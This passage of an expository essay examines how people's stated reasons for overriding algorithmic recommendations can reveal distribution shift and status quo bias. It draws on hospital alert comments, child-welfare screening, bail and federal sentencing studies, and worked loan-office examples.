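A stated reason also helps the office choose which loans to examine once outcomes arrive. An office that knows about the plant can examine the 10 loans it made to affected applicants in the first month. It would expect 4 defaults, and the chance of 4 or more at the old rate is about 1 in 1,000. In the full month's figures, the same 4 are hard to notice among 28 defaults.

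Stated reasons can be evidence of distribution shift only if a person sees the recommendation and is free to reject it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI report some X-rays without a radiologist, and points out that hospitals would then lose the audits they use to look for discrepancies between reports. It suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays the AI had classified as normal.

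The example may also make reasons look more useful than they are in practice, because it assumes that the right code already exists and that officers use it only when it applies. A list of codes written before the closure might have nothing closer than "other". Free-text comments aren't limited to a preset list, and hospitals have collected many of them.

### Override comments in hospitals

Hospital software shows doctors and nurses alerts based on rules, such as a reminder to prescribe a beta blocker to anyone with coronary artery disease. Users can often type a comment when they override an alert. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed that some comments were angry, which led to a study of whether comments could reveal faulty rules. The study, *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018), used comments from May 2015 to March 2017. During that time,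 282 rules showed at least one alert to a user, and 120 of those rules received at least 10 comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments.

A reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 in all, and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer classified a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. If no alert had done so but the logic omitted an important fact in at least one patient's chart, the rule was "not broken, but could be improved". A second reviewer checked the findings, and the two discussed disagreements. They classified 62 rules as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as not broken. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all active rules in the system.

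The comments often explained what had gone wrong. Doctors complained that the beta blocker reminder appeared for patients who were already taking carvedilol, a beta blocker. The software had filed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blocker", a class that the rule didn't include. Another rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After engineers corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

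Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways to rank the 120 rules so that faulty ones came first. The simplest ranked rules by the proportion of their alerts that drew a comment. The "cranky comments" method used the proportion of comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance. The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model of word frequencies, trained on 10 comments per rule that a person had labelled as worth investigating or not.

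| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 10 | In the top 20 | In the top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of comments | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Cranky comments | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A random order would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking by frequency did worse than that, while using a list of words that express irritation did nearly as well as the trained classifier. This is good evidence that the content of comments matters more than their number.

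The 26% figure is a lower bound, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments. But a rule counted as "broken" after one faulty alert, so the figure doesn't measure how often the rules went wrong. The ranking scores may also slightly overstate how well the methods work, since the reviewers had used the comments to decide which alerts to investigate.

Aaron and colleagues didn't examine how the comments changed over time, and some of the faults may have been there since the rule went live. They present finding such faults as a strength, since methods that look for changes in how often an alert fires can't find a rule that has always been wrong. But they showed only that comments can reveal faults, not that they can reveal distribution shift.

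*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach closer to real-time detection. Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. (The abstract calls this 30 months, but the dates span 41.) Staff at both organisations reviewed the comments daily, and users could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on any alert and type an explanation.

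In one case, an engineer's temporary change to an alert about a class of antidepressants reached the live system by mistake, and the alert began to appear for every adult patient. Complaints came through the feedback faces within minutes of clinics opening. The team fixed the error within four hours, well before the usual helpdesk process would have alerted them to it. In another case, a single override comment led staff to a preoperative alert that also failed to recognise carvedilol, and correcting it cut the alert's firing rate by 97%. A user at a small community hospital complained about an alert asking doctors to assign each patient a primary team. The hospital had no primary teams, so the alert had been firing for every patient.

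Stated reasons are a noisy signal of distribution shift. In a random sample of 200 pieces of feedback, 19% reported that an alert had fired inappropriately, while 22% gave a clinical exception or another reason for overriding an alert, such as that the patient was going home that day. Mass General Brigham's team spent an average of an hour per working day on the reviews, plus up to half an hour for closer investigation. Neither team investigated face ratings that came without a comment, because a frown alone didn't show what had annoyed the user.

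A study at the Mayo Clinic describes overrides that rose because practice had changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts from January to June 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides were stable for eight of the eleven and rose sharply for the other three. One of the three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site.

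The dashboards showed the jump but not its cause. A panel of more than thirty experts didn't recognise the alert, and technical staff found no errors in its logic and no recent changes to it. People interviewed at the site explained that the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses, many of them new, with what they regarded as the infection control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended making the alert silent and restricting it to infection control administrators.

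A short comment on each override might have helped the clinic discover the change in masking sooner, though probably not the other causes, which came out in conversation. Knowing which events to look for would also have helped the investigators. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, propose that organisations record what their experts know about events that cause concept drift, so that whoever is on call can consult it. Masking policy would have been an obvious topic to include.

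### Whether people can tell when the system is wrong

Override comments are useful for detecting shift only if people override a system more often when it is wrong. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, which Green cited as a place where staff caught an algorithm's errors, provided an accidental test of this. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" (send someone to investigate) a report of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the call a mandatory screen-in, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A glitch made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers saw the wrong score for some families.

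De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones. Workers screened in 66% of calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those with an underestimated score and around 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they were right to screen in more of the underestimated calls. In that range, more than half of the screened-in calls with underestimated scores led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other screened-in calls.

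The workers could do this without knowing about the glitch. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had experience making these decisions without a score. But the tool showed them only a number, so they couldn't see that it had counted a family's history as zero. Nobody discovered the glitch until some time after the tool went into use, although the workers' decisions had reflected it all along.

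De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions and scores, not stated reasons. If workers had written "long history with us" on dozens of low-scoring calls, a supervisor might have checked the history inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the glitch themselves if the tool had displayed its inputs. They add that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped consulting the records.

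People who have only the system's inputs do much less well. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created covariate shifts. For two tasks about defendants, they trained an AI model on defendants above their mid-twenties and tested it on younger ones as well. For a third task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography, they trained it on longer texts and added shorter ones to the test. They recruited 1,296 online workers for each task, and each worker judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. Only some of the workers had help from the AI.

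| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the terms of pretrial release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending within two years | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession from a biography | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

People working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on familiar cases. The gap generally narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but people with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone. On the two tasks about defendants, people were less likely to agree with a wrong prediction when the case was unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people can offer complementary insight under distribution shift. But the same pattern appeared among participants who never saw the AI's predictions, so it shows only that people's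 own judgments coincided with the AI's errors less often, not that they recognised those errors.

The experiment also illustrates how a shift can affect staff as well as the system. Unaided people were about 5 points less accurate on younger defendants, even though nobody had trained them on older ones. They were not judges, and they saw only seven facts about each defendant, so they had nothing like a loan officer's local knowledge about the plant. But officers could be in the same position if something changes that nobody in town has heard about. If they and the model have both learned that homeowners repay, and that stops being true, the officers will agree with the model and write no reasons, so an absence of new reasons is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

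Methods that learn from experts can also have this problem. *ASAT* (2025) asks experts to label cases, then uses the labels to adjust a detector of unfamiliar inputs while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the kinds of unfamiliar inputs don't change over time. The first assumption would fail if the experts had missed the same shift as the model.

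Outcomes are the main protection against a shared mistake, even when they arrive late. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies systems that either make a prediction or pass the case to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. When the expert's accuracy followed the pattern in the training data, feedback on whether the expert had been right helped only a little, but it still helped when delayed by up to 10 time steps. When the expert's accuracy dipped unexpectedly, feedback helped more, and the benefit grew with the size of the dip.

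### Gradual change and fashions in reasons

The plant could also shed its workers over several years. Suppose uses of the code "local employer closed" start at 0.2 a month and rise by 0.2 every month. An office that compares each month with the one before will never see a rise worth investigating. If the office instead keeps the original rate as its baseline and investigates whenever officers use the code three times in a month, it has about an even chance of starting an investigation by the eighth month.

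That calculation assumes that officers keep noticing changes. People can get used to a slow decline without thinking it worth mentioning, and an officer who joined halfway through may think a half-empty plant is normal. Statistical monitoring has a similar weakness. Solozobov notes that gradual drift can stay below a detector's threshold for a long time. An office could ask its longest-serving officers once a year what has changed in the town, so that it doesn't rely only on individual cases prompting them to write changes down.

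A reason can also become popular without any change in the world. Suppose a manager mentions job losses at a staff meeting, and officers begin to choose "local employer closed" for applicants they would have refused anyway. The code could easily reach 10 uses a month. The figure of once in 870 months would then not apply, because it is valid only if officers choose codes independently, and ten officers repeating what one manager said provide no more evidence than the manager alone.

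The office can check some of this from its own files. If the coded applicants never worked for an employer that closed, officers are using the code only because it has become popular. If the total number of refusals has risen by about 10 a month, officers are making different decisions, but if the total is steady and other codes have become rarer, they are probably just recording the same refusals under a different code.

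Overrides may also rise because people are tired of the system. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, which would look like a failing model to anyone who only counted overrides. Comments deteriorate too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 68% of the free-text reasons in two Saudi hospitals were meaningless characters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of clinicians' overrides among the signals hospitals should monitor. It makes senior clinicians and safety teams responsible for separating random variation from systematic bias or drift.

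One way to do that is to test the people with cases that can't have changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that having an AI "judge", which grades the output of clinical AI systems, re-score a fixed set of cases can reveal whether the judge itself has changed. The loan office could similarly give its officers the same thirty old applications every six months, mixed in with new ones. The set should leave out plant workers, whom officers have good reason to judge differently now. If officers start refusing applications in the set that they used to approve, their standards have changed. A fixed set can't show how well officers judge current applicants, so the office would also need an experienced colleague to review a sample of recent decisions, including some where the officer accepted the recommendation.

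## Status quo bias in recommendations and in overrides

A system can also give bad recommendations when nothing in the world has changed, because the practice it learned from was bad all along. In the invented loan office, officers once refused anyone with a long gap in employment, and the model still marks down applicants like the carer. Officers' reasons for overriding the model could help the office notice this, but officers can also be attached to the old practice, and their reasons may then defend it.

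### Three ways in which old practice survives

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people do nothing or keep to a current or previous decision more often than a standard model of rational choice predicts. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, and one question asked how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose from a plain list of investments, while others read that much of the money was already in one of them. Options were more popular when they were presented as the status quo. The authors estimated that if two options were equally popular when neither was the status quo, making one the status quo would raise its share to 59%. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options.

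*Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot present three of the scenarios. After a simple opening task, the results matched the earlier ones in two of the three.

Preferring existing practice can be sensible, since change has drawbacks. In an organisation that uses algorithmic recommendations, this preference can become a bias in three ways.

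| | Where it arises | Example in the loan office | Effect on stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited practice | In the data the model learned from | The model repeats the old handbook's rule about career gaps | Reasons can expose the rule |
| Default effect | In people who have seen a recommendation | An officer thinks the carer will repay, but declines because the software says so | Officers override less, so they write fewer reasons |
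| Habit | In people who are used to the old practice | The office corrects the model, but officers go on refusing carers | Reasons can bring the old rule back |

Inherited practice in a model is a bias only in an extended sense, because the model has no attachment to it. The default effect and habit are biases of people, and they can conflict. When software recommends a new action, the default effect makes people more likely to accept it, while habit makes them more likely to keep doing what they did before.

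### Lock-in

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning legal rules into software makes them harder to change, a problem she calls *technological–legal lock-in*. Judges change the common law gradually, as they meet new cases and as younger judges replace older ones. Software stays the same until somebody retrains it, which may not happen unless an authority requires updates and pays for them. Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying can make a program as hard to amend as a statute, and its rules are less visible. Crootof compares them to the highways and zoning rules that American communities used after 1948 to entrench segregation. People later attributed that segregation to residents' choices.

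Crootof doubts that letting judges override the software is enough. Courts would adopt such systems partly to limit discretion to unusual cases, but when social attitudes change, the unfair results occur in ordinary cases. Judges may also come to see the software's way of framing a case as the only way, and may lose the skill or confidence to question it, especially if critics scrutinise them more when they disagree with the software.

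Crootof accepts that lock-in has benefits, because a society may want some rules, such as those in its constitution, to be hard to erode. That defence applies only to rules that somebody chose to protect, and nobody at the loan office made that choice for the rule about career gaps.

Crootof presents an argument without measurements, but a small calculation shows how followed recommendations can become the next training data. Suppose the office's file holds 100 applicants with long career gaps. Officers refused 90 of them under the handbook, and the model's builders counted those refusals as bad loans. The other 10 borrowed and repaid. A model trained only on these records would estimate the risk at 90%, far above the office's 8% cut-off. Fifty more such applicants arrive in each of the next five years, and 6% of them would default if given loans. The office then retrains the model.

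| What officers did for five years | What the office counts as a bad loan | Bad loans / records used | New estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed every recommendation to decline | Refusals and defaults | 340 / 350 | 97% |
| Lent to 10 of the 50 each year | Refusals and defaults | 293 / 350 | 84% |
| Lent to 10 of the 50 each year | Defaults only | 3 / 60 | 5% |

If officers follow every recommendation, the model becomes more confident in its mistake without any new evidence about who repays. Overrides alone barely help, because the 200 new refusals outweigh the 50 new loans. The office also has to stop counting refusals as bad loans, and the officers' reasons can help it find that mistake. If officers keep writing "the gap was for family care, and we dropped that rule years ago", somebody may ask where the model got the rule.

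The officers' reasons wouldn't have been enough on their own either. If officers had complained about the rule but followed the recommendations, the office could have removed the refusals from the data, leaving only 10 old loans to learn from. Even the 5% in the last row is uncertain. Three defaults in 60 loans are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, and the officers chose applicants they expected to repay. The office would have good grounds to lend to more people with career gaps and watch the results, but not yet to conclude that they are safe borrowers.

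### Recommendations as defaults

Officers can correct inherited practice only if they are willing to override recommendations. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models why they might be unwilling. Recommendations are usually assumed to change what people believe about a case. In this model they also change people's preferences, because a mistake is worse for them if they made it against the recommendation. They may fear an audit or public criticism. They may also feel the mistake as a loss relative to the outcome if they had complied, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

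Let g be the cost of refusing a good borrower and b the cost of lending to one who defaults. An officer who cares only about these costs should lend when the probability of default is at most

g / (g + b).

If g is 8 and b is 92, this gives the office's 8% cut-off. Now suppose an officer who lends against a recommendation to decline suffers an extra personal cost Δ if the borrower defaults. Her cut-off for those applicants falls to

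g / (g + b + Δ).

If Δ is 60, the cut-off is 5%. Suppose she has met the carer and puts the risk at 6%, even after taking the software's output into account. The office would want her to lend, but she declines.

The model also allows for an extra penalty when someone overrides a recommendation to take the risk and the safe choice turns out to be wrong. This penalty is probably small in lending and bail. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that mistakes in these settings are visible only after a lenient decision, so nobody blames an officer for refusing a good borrower.

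McLaughlin and Spiess use a stylised example of the model to show how the extra cost affects overrides. The officer and the algorithm each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and neither has access to the other's. The loan goes bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends declining if its number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, an officer with no recommendation gets 25% of decisions wrong. The table shows what happens when she gets one.

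| Extra cost of a default after overriding | Decisions wrong | "Decline" recommendations she overrides | Decisions wrong if the algorithm gives no recommendation in the middle third of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Twice the ordinary cost of a mistake | 14.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| So large that she never risks it | 18.8% | 0% | 11.1% |

Recommendations help here even when the extra penalty is very large, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation does more harm than good.

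The third column matters most for learning from reasons. When the extra cost is twice the ordinary one, half the overrides of "decline" disappear. The officer was less sure about these, but she would still have been right in about 62% of them. Overrides of "approve" do not change, because they carry no extra cost. The office's file therefore contains twice as many reasons for refusing loans as for granting them, whereas the numbers would be equal without the extra cost. If the office learned from the file without allowing for this, it would make the software too strict.

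McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. If people are afraid to reject a particular recommendation, the designer can have the algorithm make it less often. The algorithm can also return "don't know" when it is least certain. The officer then knows that the case is borderline and is free to use her own information, since she has no recommendation to contradict. In the last column, the algorithm recommends "approve" when its number is in the lowest third, recommends "decline" when it is in the highest third, and makes no recommendation in between. This helps even an officer who doesn't fear blame, but it helps more if she does. The same reasoning applies to risk scores that people read as recommendations, although withholding a score also discards information.

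If a borderline case has no recommendation, the officer has nothing to override. An office that adopts this remedy would also have to ask officers for their reasons in some of those cases to learn what they know.

### The Kentucky experiment

Albright tests whether recommendations affect judges by protecting them from blame, using a 2011 Kentucky law that added a recommendation of no money bail to an existing risk assessment. If recommendations only give judges information about risk, the law should have changed nothing. If they also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient in the cases with a recommendation.

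Lenient decisions rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, where the law recommended nothing. The rise was about 40% near the cut-off, where judges received a recommendation for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14. Albright treats these figures as upper limits on the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk assessment, which some may have ignored before. She estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases, and so puts the effect of the recommendation itself near the cut-off at 30–40%.

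She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without help that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points. This is hard to explain if the recommendation only gave judges information. McKay quotes Albright's interpretation that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now fall on the legislature.

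In Kentucky, the default effect pushed judges away from their old practice, since they had been lenient in only 32% of the cases that the law now covered. But a 50% rise brings that figure to only 48%, so judges still set money bail against the recommendation about half the time. Some may have known something about the defendant and others may have been acting out of habit, but their decisions alone don't show which.

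### Learning to agree

People who see recommendations every day may also change how they judge cases before they see the recommendation. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online workers to predict how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. One group never saw an algorithm's prediction. Another made its own prediction, always saw the algorithm's, and could then revise. A third did the same but saw the algorithm's prediction only when a second model predicted that it would be more accurate than the worker's own, which happened 37% of the time.

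Workers who always saw the advice learned to imitate it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, as is typical of models trained to minimise squared error. Workers without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. Workers who always saw the advice almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first predictions, while those who were shown it selectively still predicted zero 11.0% of the time.

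Organisations sometimes ask people to record their own judgment before showing them the recommendation, so that they think independently. The workers in Noti and Chen's study recorded theirs first and still came to imitate the algorithm. An officer who has come to weigh career gaps the way the model does will sincerely agree with its recommendation, so she won't override it and nobody will ask her for a reason.

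Selective advice also made final predictions slightly more accurate than constant advice, but workers who received it classified 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low risk, compared with 42% among those who always saw the advice. When they saw a prediction that differed from their own, they also adopted it exactly 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for workers who always saw the advice. Some of that gap may reflect better-chosen advice. But among workers who received advice at random, those who happened to receive it less often also followed it more. Withholding recommendations in borderline cases could therefore make people less willing to override the ones they do see.

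Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change in people's decision criterion that accuracy figures do not show. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. The *criterion* is how much evidence a person needs before saying yes. It equals −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)], where Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. People with a lower criterion find more of the real themes but also accept more false ones.

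Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people who had no help, those who saw a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had one 0.34 lower. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant change, but they took 48.5 seconds a puzzle instead of 28.9. For someone with a criterion of 1.16, roughly the starting level in the study, and an average ability to tell real themes from false ones (an assumed sensitivity of 1), false alarms would rise from about 5% to 7% with a recommendation and 9% with an added explanation.

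Knowing more about the task made people better at it but didn't protect them from the shift. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which goes too far, since their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles. We don't know whether judges or doctors would respond in the same way. If they did, they probably wouldn't report it. Most of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students readily accepted that people in general favour the status quo, but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves.

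### Telling a habit from a reason

Suppose the office corrects its model so that it now recommends approving the carer, and several officers override the recommendation. If the office assumes the officers are right and writes their reasons into the software, it restores the handbook's rule. This resembles suppression bias, except that these officers could easily carry out the recommendation and override it because they aren't used to it.

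*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. If people say that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse, and that changing it in the other direction would too, they should explain why the present value is the best one. The rationale, as quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, is that few of the many values a quantity can take are optimal, so it would be surprising if the present value were one of them.

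The test suits the office's 8% cut-off. An officer who objects to both 10% and 6% has to explain why 8% is better than either. He can do this by showing that lending to a defaulter costs 11.5 times as much as refusing a good borrower, because that ratio gives a cut-off of 8%. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook a way to meet its burden of proof.

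Most overrides are not about a quantity, though. The officer either lends or doesn't. A variant of the test handles these by swapping which option is the existing practice, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did in their questionnaires:

1. Write down the existing practice, the recommended action and the officer's reason for preferring the existing practice.
2. Imagine that the office had always done what the software now recommends, and that the software was proposing the present practice as something new. Leave the facts about the applicant unchanged.
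3. Ask whether the reason would still support the same action.

"The town's main employer has closed" passes the test, because plant workers would be just as likely to default if the office had always refused them. "We have always refused people with long gaps" fails, because in an imagined office that had always approved them, the same appeal to past practice would be a reason to approve the carer. Many real reasons are harder to classify.

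A nurse rejects a new infusion pump setting because "the ward knows the old one, and people will make mistakes". This reason fails the test because it would count against the old setting if the ward had always used the new one. The risk of mistakes is real, but it comes from the change and doesn't show which setting is better once everyone has learned the new one. The hospital should train staff and introduce the setting gradually, and it shouldn't teach the system that the old setting is best.

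A loan officer declines an applicant because "we turned down her neighbour last month in the same position". This reason also fails, since in the imagined office the neighbour would have got a loan. People do have a fair claim to the same treatment as others in their position, and Crootof counts this among the things that make law legitimate. But consistency supports any practice, good or bad, so it is a reason to change the rule for everybody on an announced date, or to invite the neighbour to apply again, rather than to keep the rule for ever.

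A doctor rejects a recommendation because "nobody has tried this in patients over 80, and we know how they do on the old drug". If practice were reversed, the old drug would be the untried one. The test could mislead here, because experience with a treatment is evidence about it, and the doctor has more evidence about the old drug. The hospital should check whether doctors have that experience. Doctors have seen how patients do on the old drug, but the loan office learned nothing about whether people with career gaps repay from its long history of refusing them.

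An old rule may also be based on experience that nobody remembers well enough to describe. The office should therefore investigate a reason that fails the test before discarding it.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because the test applies to the stated reason and not to the officer's motive. "I know the family" passes whether the officer has useful knowledge or is doing a favour, since neither depends on what the office usually does. An officer who is used to refusing people with gaps can write "her skills may be out of date", which also passes.

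An office that suspects habit could test for it in a training session. It would give all its officers the same invented applications, but tell half of them that current policy is to approve such people and the other half that it is to decline them. If the reason "skills may be out of date" comes mainly from officers who think the policy is to decline, they are using it to defend the policy. If it is equally common in both groups, the office should check whether long gaps predict default.

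### Federal sentencing as a long-run case

US federal courts have used a formula to recommend sentences since 1987, and judges have had to give reasons for departing from it. The court works out an offence level from 1 to 43 by adding and subtracting points for features of the crime, such as the quantity of a drug. Points for earlier sentences place the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. A table then gives a range for each combination of level and category, such as 33 to 41 months in prison for level 20 in the lowest category. The range was largely binding until the Supreme Court made it advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005).

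The US Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the guidelines, deliberately based the formula on past practice. It began by examining what judges had done in 10,000 earlier cases and then adjusted that practice, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Rita v. United States* (2007). The formula probably also acts as a default. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence under Maryland's separate state guidelines changed the sentences that judges gave. In the federal courts, complying is also easier than departing. Under *Rita*, appeal courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and a brief explanation from the judge can be enough, while federal law requires a specific written reason for a sentence outside the range.

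*Rita* also describes how the formula should improve. Judges who depart from the range in particular cases give their reasons, and appeal courts review the results. The Commission collects the decisions, consults prosecutors, defence lawyers and researchers, and revises the guidelines. Few other institutions have tried to learn from stated reasons on this scale or for this long.

Crack cocaine sentencing was a severe test of this process. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Commission built the ratio into its drug guidelines instead of working from past sentences. It soon came to think the ratio was wrong and in 1995 proposed treating the two forms equally, but Congress blocked the change. Crootof cites this disparity when she argues that overrides can't fix a rule whose ordinary results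 have come to seem unfair. A judge who thought the ratio unjust could not point to anything unusual about the case at hand.

Derrick Kimbrough's guideline range for crack, powder and firearm offences was 228 to 270 months. The trial judge noted that it would have been 97 to 106 months if all the cocaine had been powder, and sentenced him to 180 months, the lowest term the statutes allowed. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a judge could consider the disparity between crack and powder sentences even in an ordinary case, partly because the Sentencing Commission had not based the crack guideline on its usual study of data and experience. Judges could now override the guideline because they disagreed with the rule itself, and could give that as their reason.

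The ratio passes the swap test only if the reasons for it are true. The claim that crack is far more dangerous would justify longer sentences whatever courts had done before, but the Commission concluded from its research that the law exaggerated the difference. A judge has reason to apply the statute because Congress chose this ratio, but the same reason would support any other ratio Congress had chosen.

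In 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the amount of crack that triggers a five-year minimum sentence to 28 grams, which reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1. Judges' stated reasons do not deserve most of the credit. The Commission had criticised the ratio in four reports between 1995 and 2007 and had already lowered its own crack guidelines slightly before *Kimbrough*. Civil rights groups had campaigned for years against a law under which about four in five federal crack defendants were Black. The Justice Department called for an end to the disparity in 2009, and senators settled on the figure of 18 as a compromise rather than estimating it from sentencing data. Judges' departures added to the pressure and showed that the objection applied to ordinary cases, but only Congress could change the minimum sentences, however many reasons judges sent to the Commission.

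The Commission has since changed how judges record their disagreement. Until 2025, a judge could leave the range through a *departure*, which relied on a ground recognised in the guidelines manual, or a *variance*, which relied on the statute's general aims of sentencing. Both count as overrides here. Amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025 removed departures as a separate step and deleted most of the grounds for them, although the manual kept a provision for defendants who help the authorities. Judges had come to rely much more on variances, and the Commission said it intended the change to have a neutral effect on sentences.

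Judges can still sentence outside the range for facts that used to justify a departure. They must still give specific reasons, which the courts send to the Commission, but they no longer have to match most of those reasons to a list of grounds written years earlier. The Commission therefore has to learn more from the reasons judges give for variances, which can include objections to the guideline itself.

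## Asking for reasons

Federal judges must explain any sentence outside the guideline range, but most organisations can choose whether to require a reason for an override, when to ask for it, what form it takes and who reads it. These choices affect what people write and how often they override.

### Whether to require a reason

Goodwin (2000) ran an experiment on forecasting a series that is regular except when foreseeable special events disturb it, as a promotion disturbs a shop's weekly sales. People can improve a statistical forecast by allowing for such events. But earlier research had found that they also change reliable forecasts unnecessarily, and ignore forecasts that would make a good starting point. Goodwin tried three remedies. One made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to explicitly request a change. Another required them to record a reason for any change. The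 third asked for an adjustment, such as "add 40", instead of a revised forecast. The default and the recorded reason both helped people make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. Asking for adjustments was less successful.

Fildes and Goodwin later surveyed 149 forecasters and carried out four case studies for *Against Your Better Judgment*, to see whether organisations followed principles that 40 experts had published in 2001. They concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they made fewer adjustments to statistical forecasts, required managers to justify adjustments in writing, and checked whether the adjustments had helped. The survey describes what companies did but doesn't test this advice.

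Requiring a reason works partly by discouraging overrides, because people who can't think of a reason, or don't want to write one, leave the recommendation alone. This helps when most overrides are mistakes, as Green's review suggests they often are. It can do harm after a distribution shift, when more overrides are needed.

Suppose loan officers make 10 justified and 30 unjustified overrides in an ordinary month, and having to write a reason stops 20% of the justified ones and 50% of the unjustified ones.

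| Month | Justified overrides if nobody has to give a reason | Justified overrides lost | Unjustified overrides prevented | Effect on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 2 | 15 | 13 fewer |
| The plant closes | 20 | 4 | 15 | 11 fewer |
| A recession hits the whole town | 100 | 20 | 15 | 5 more |

With these percentages, the requirement reduces mistakes unless justified overrides are more than 2.5 times as common as unjustified ones. It would still help after the plant closure, and officers would still write enough reasons to alert the office. In the recession it does harm, probably more than the table shows, because officers with more than three times as many reasons to write may give up more often. The office could let them attach one reason to a batch of similar cases, or stop requiring reasons for a type of override once it has enough reasons to start an investigation.

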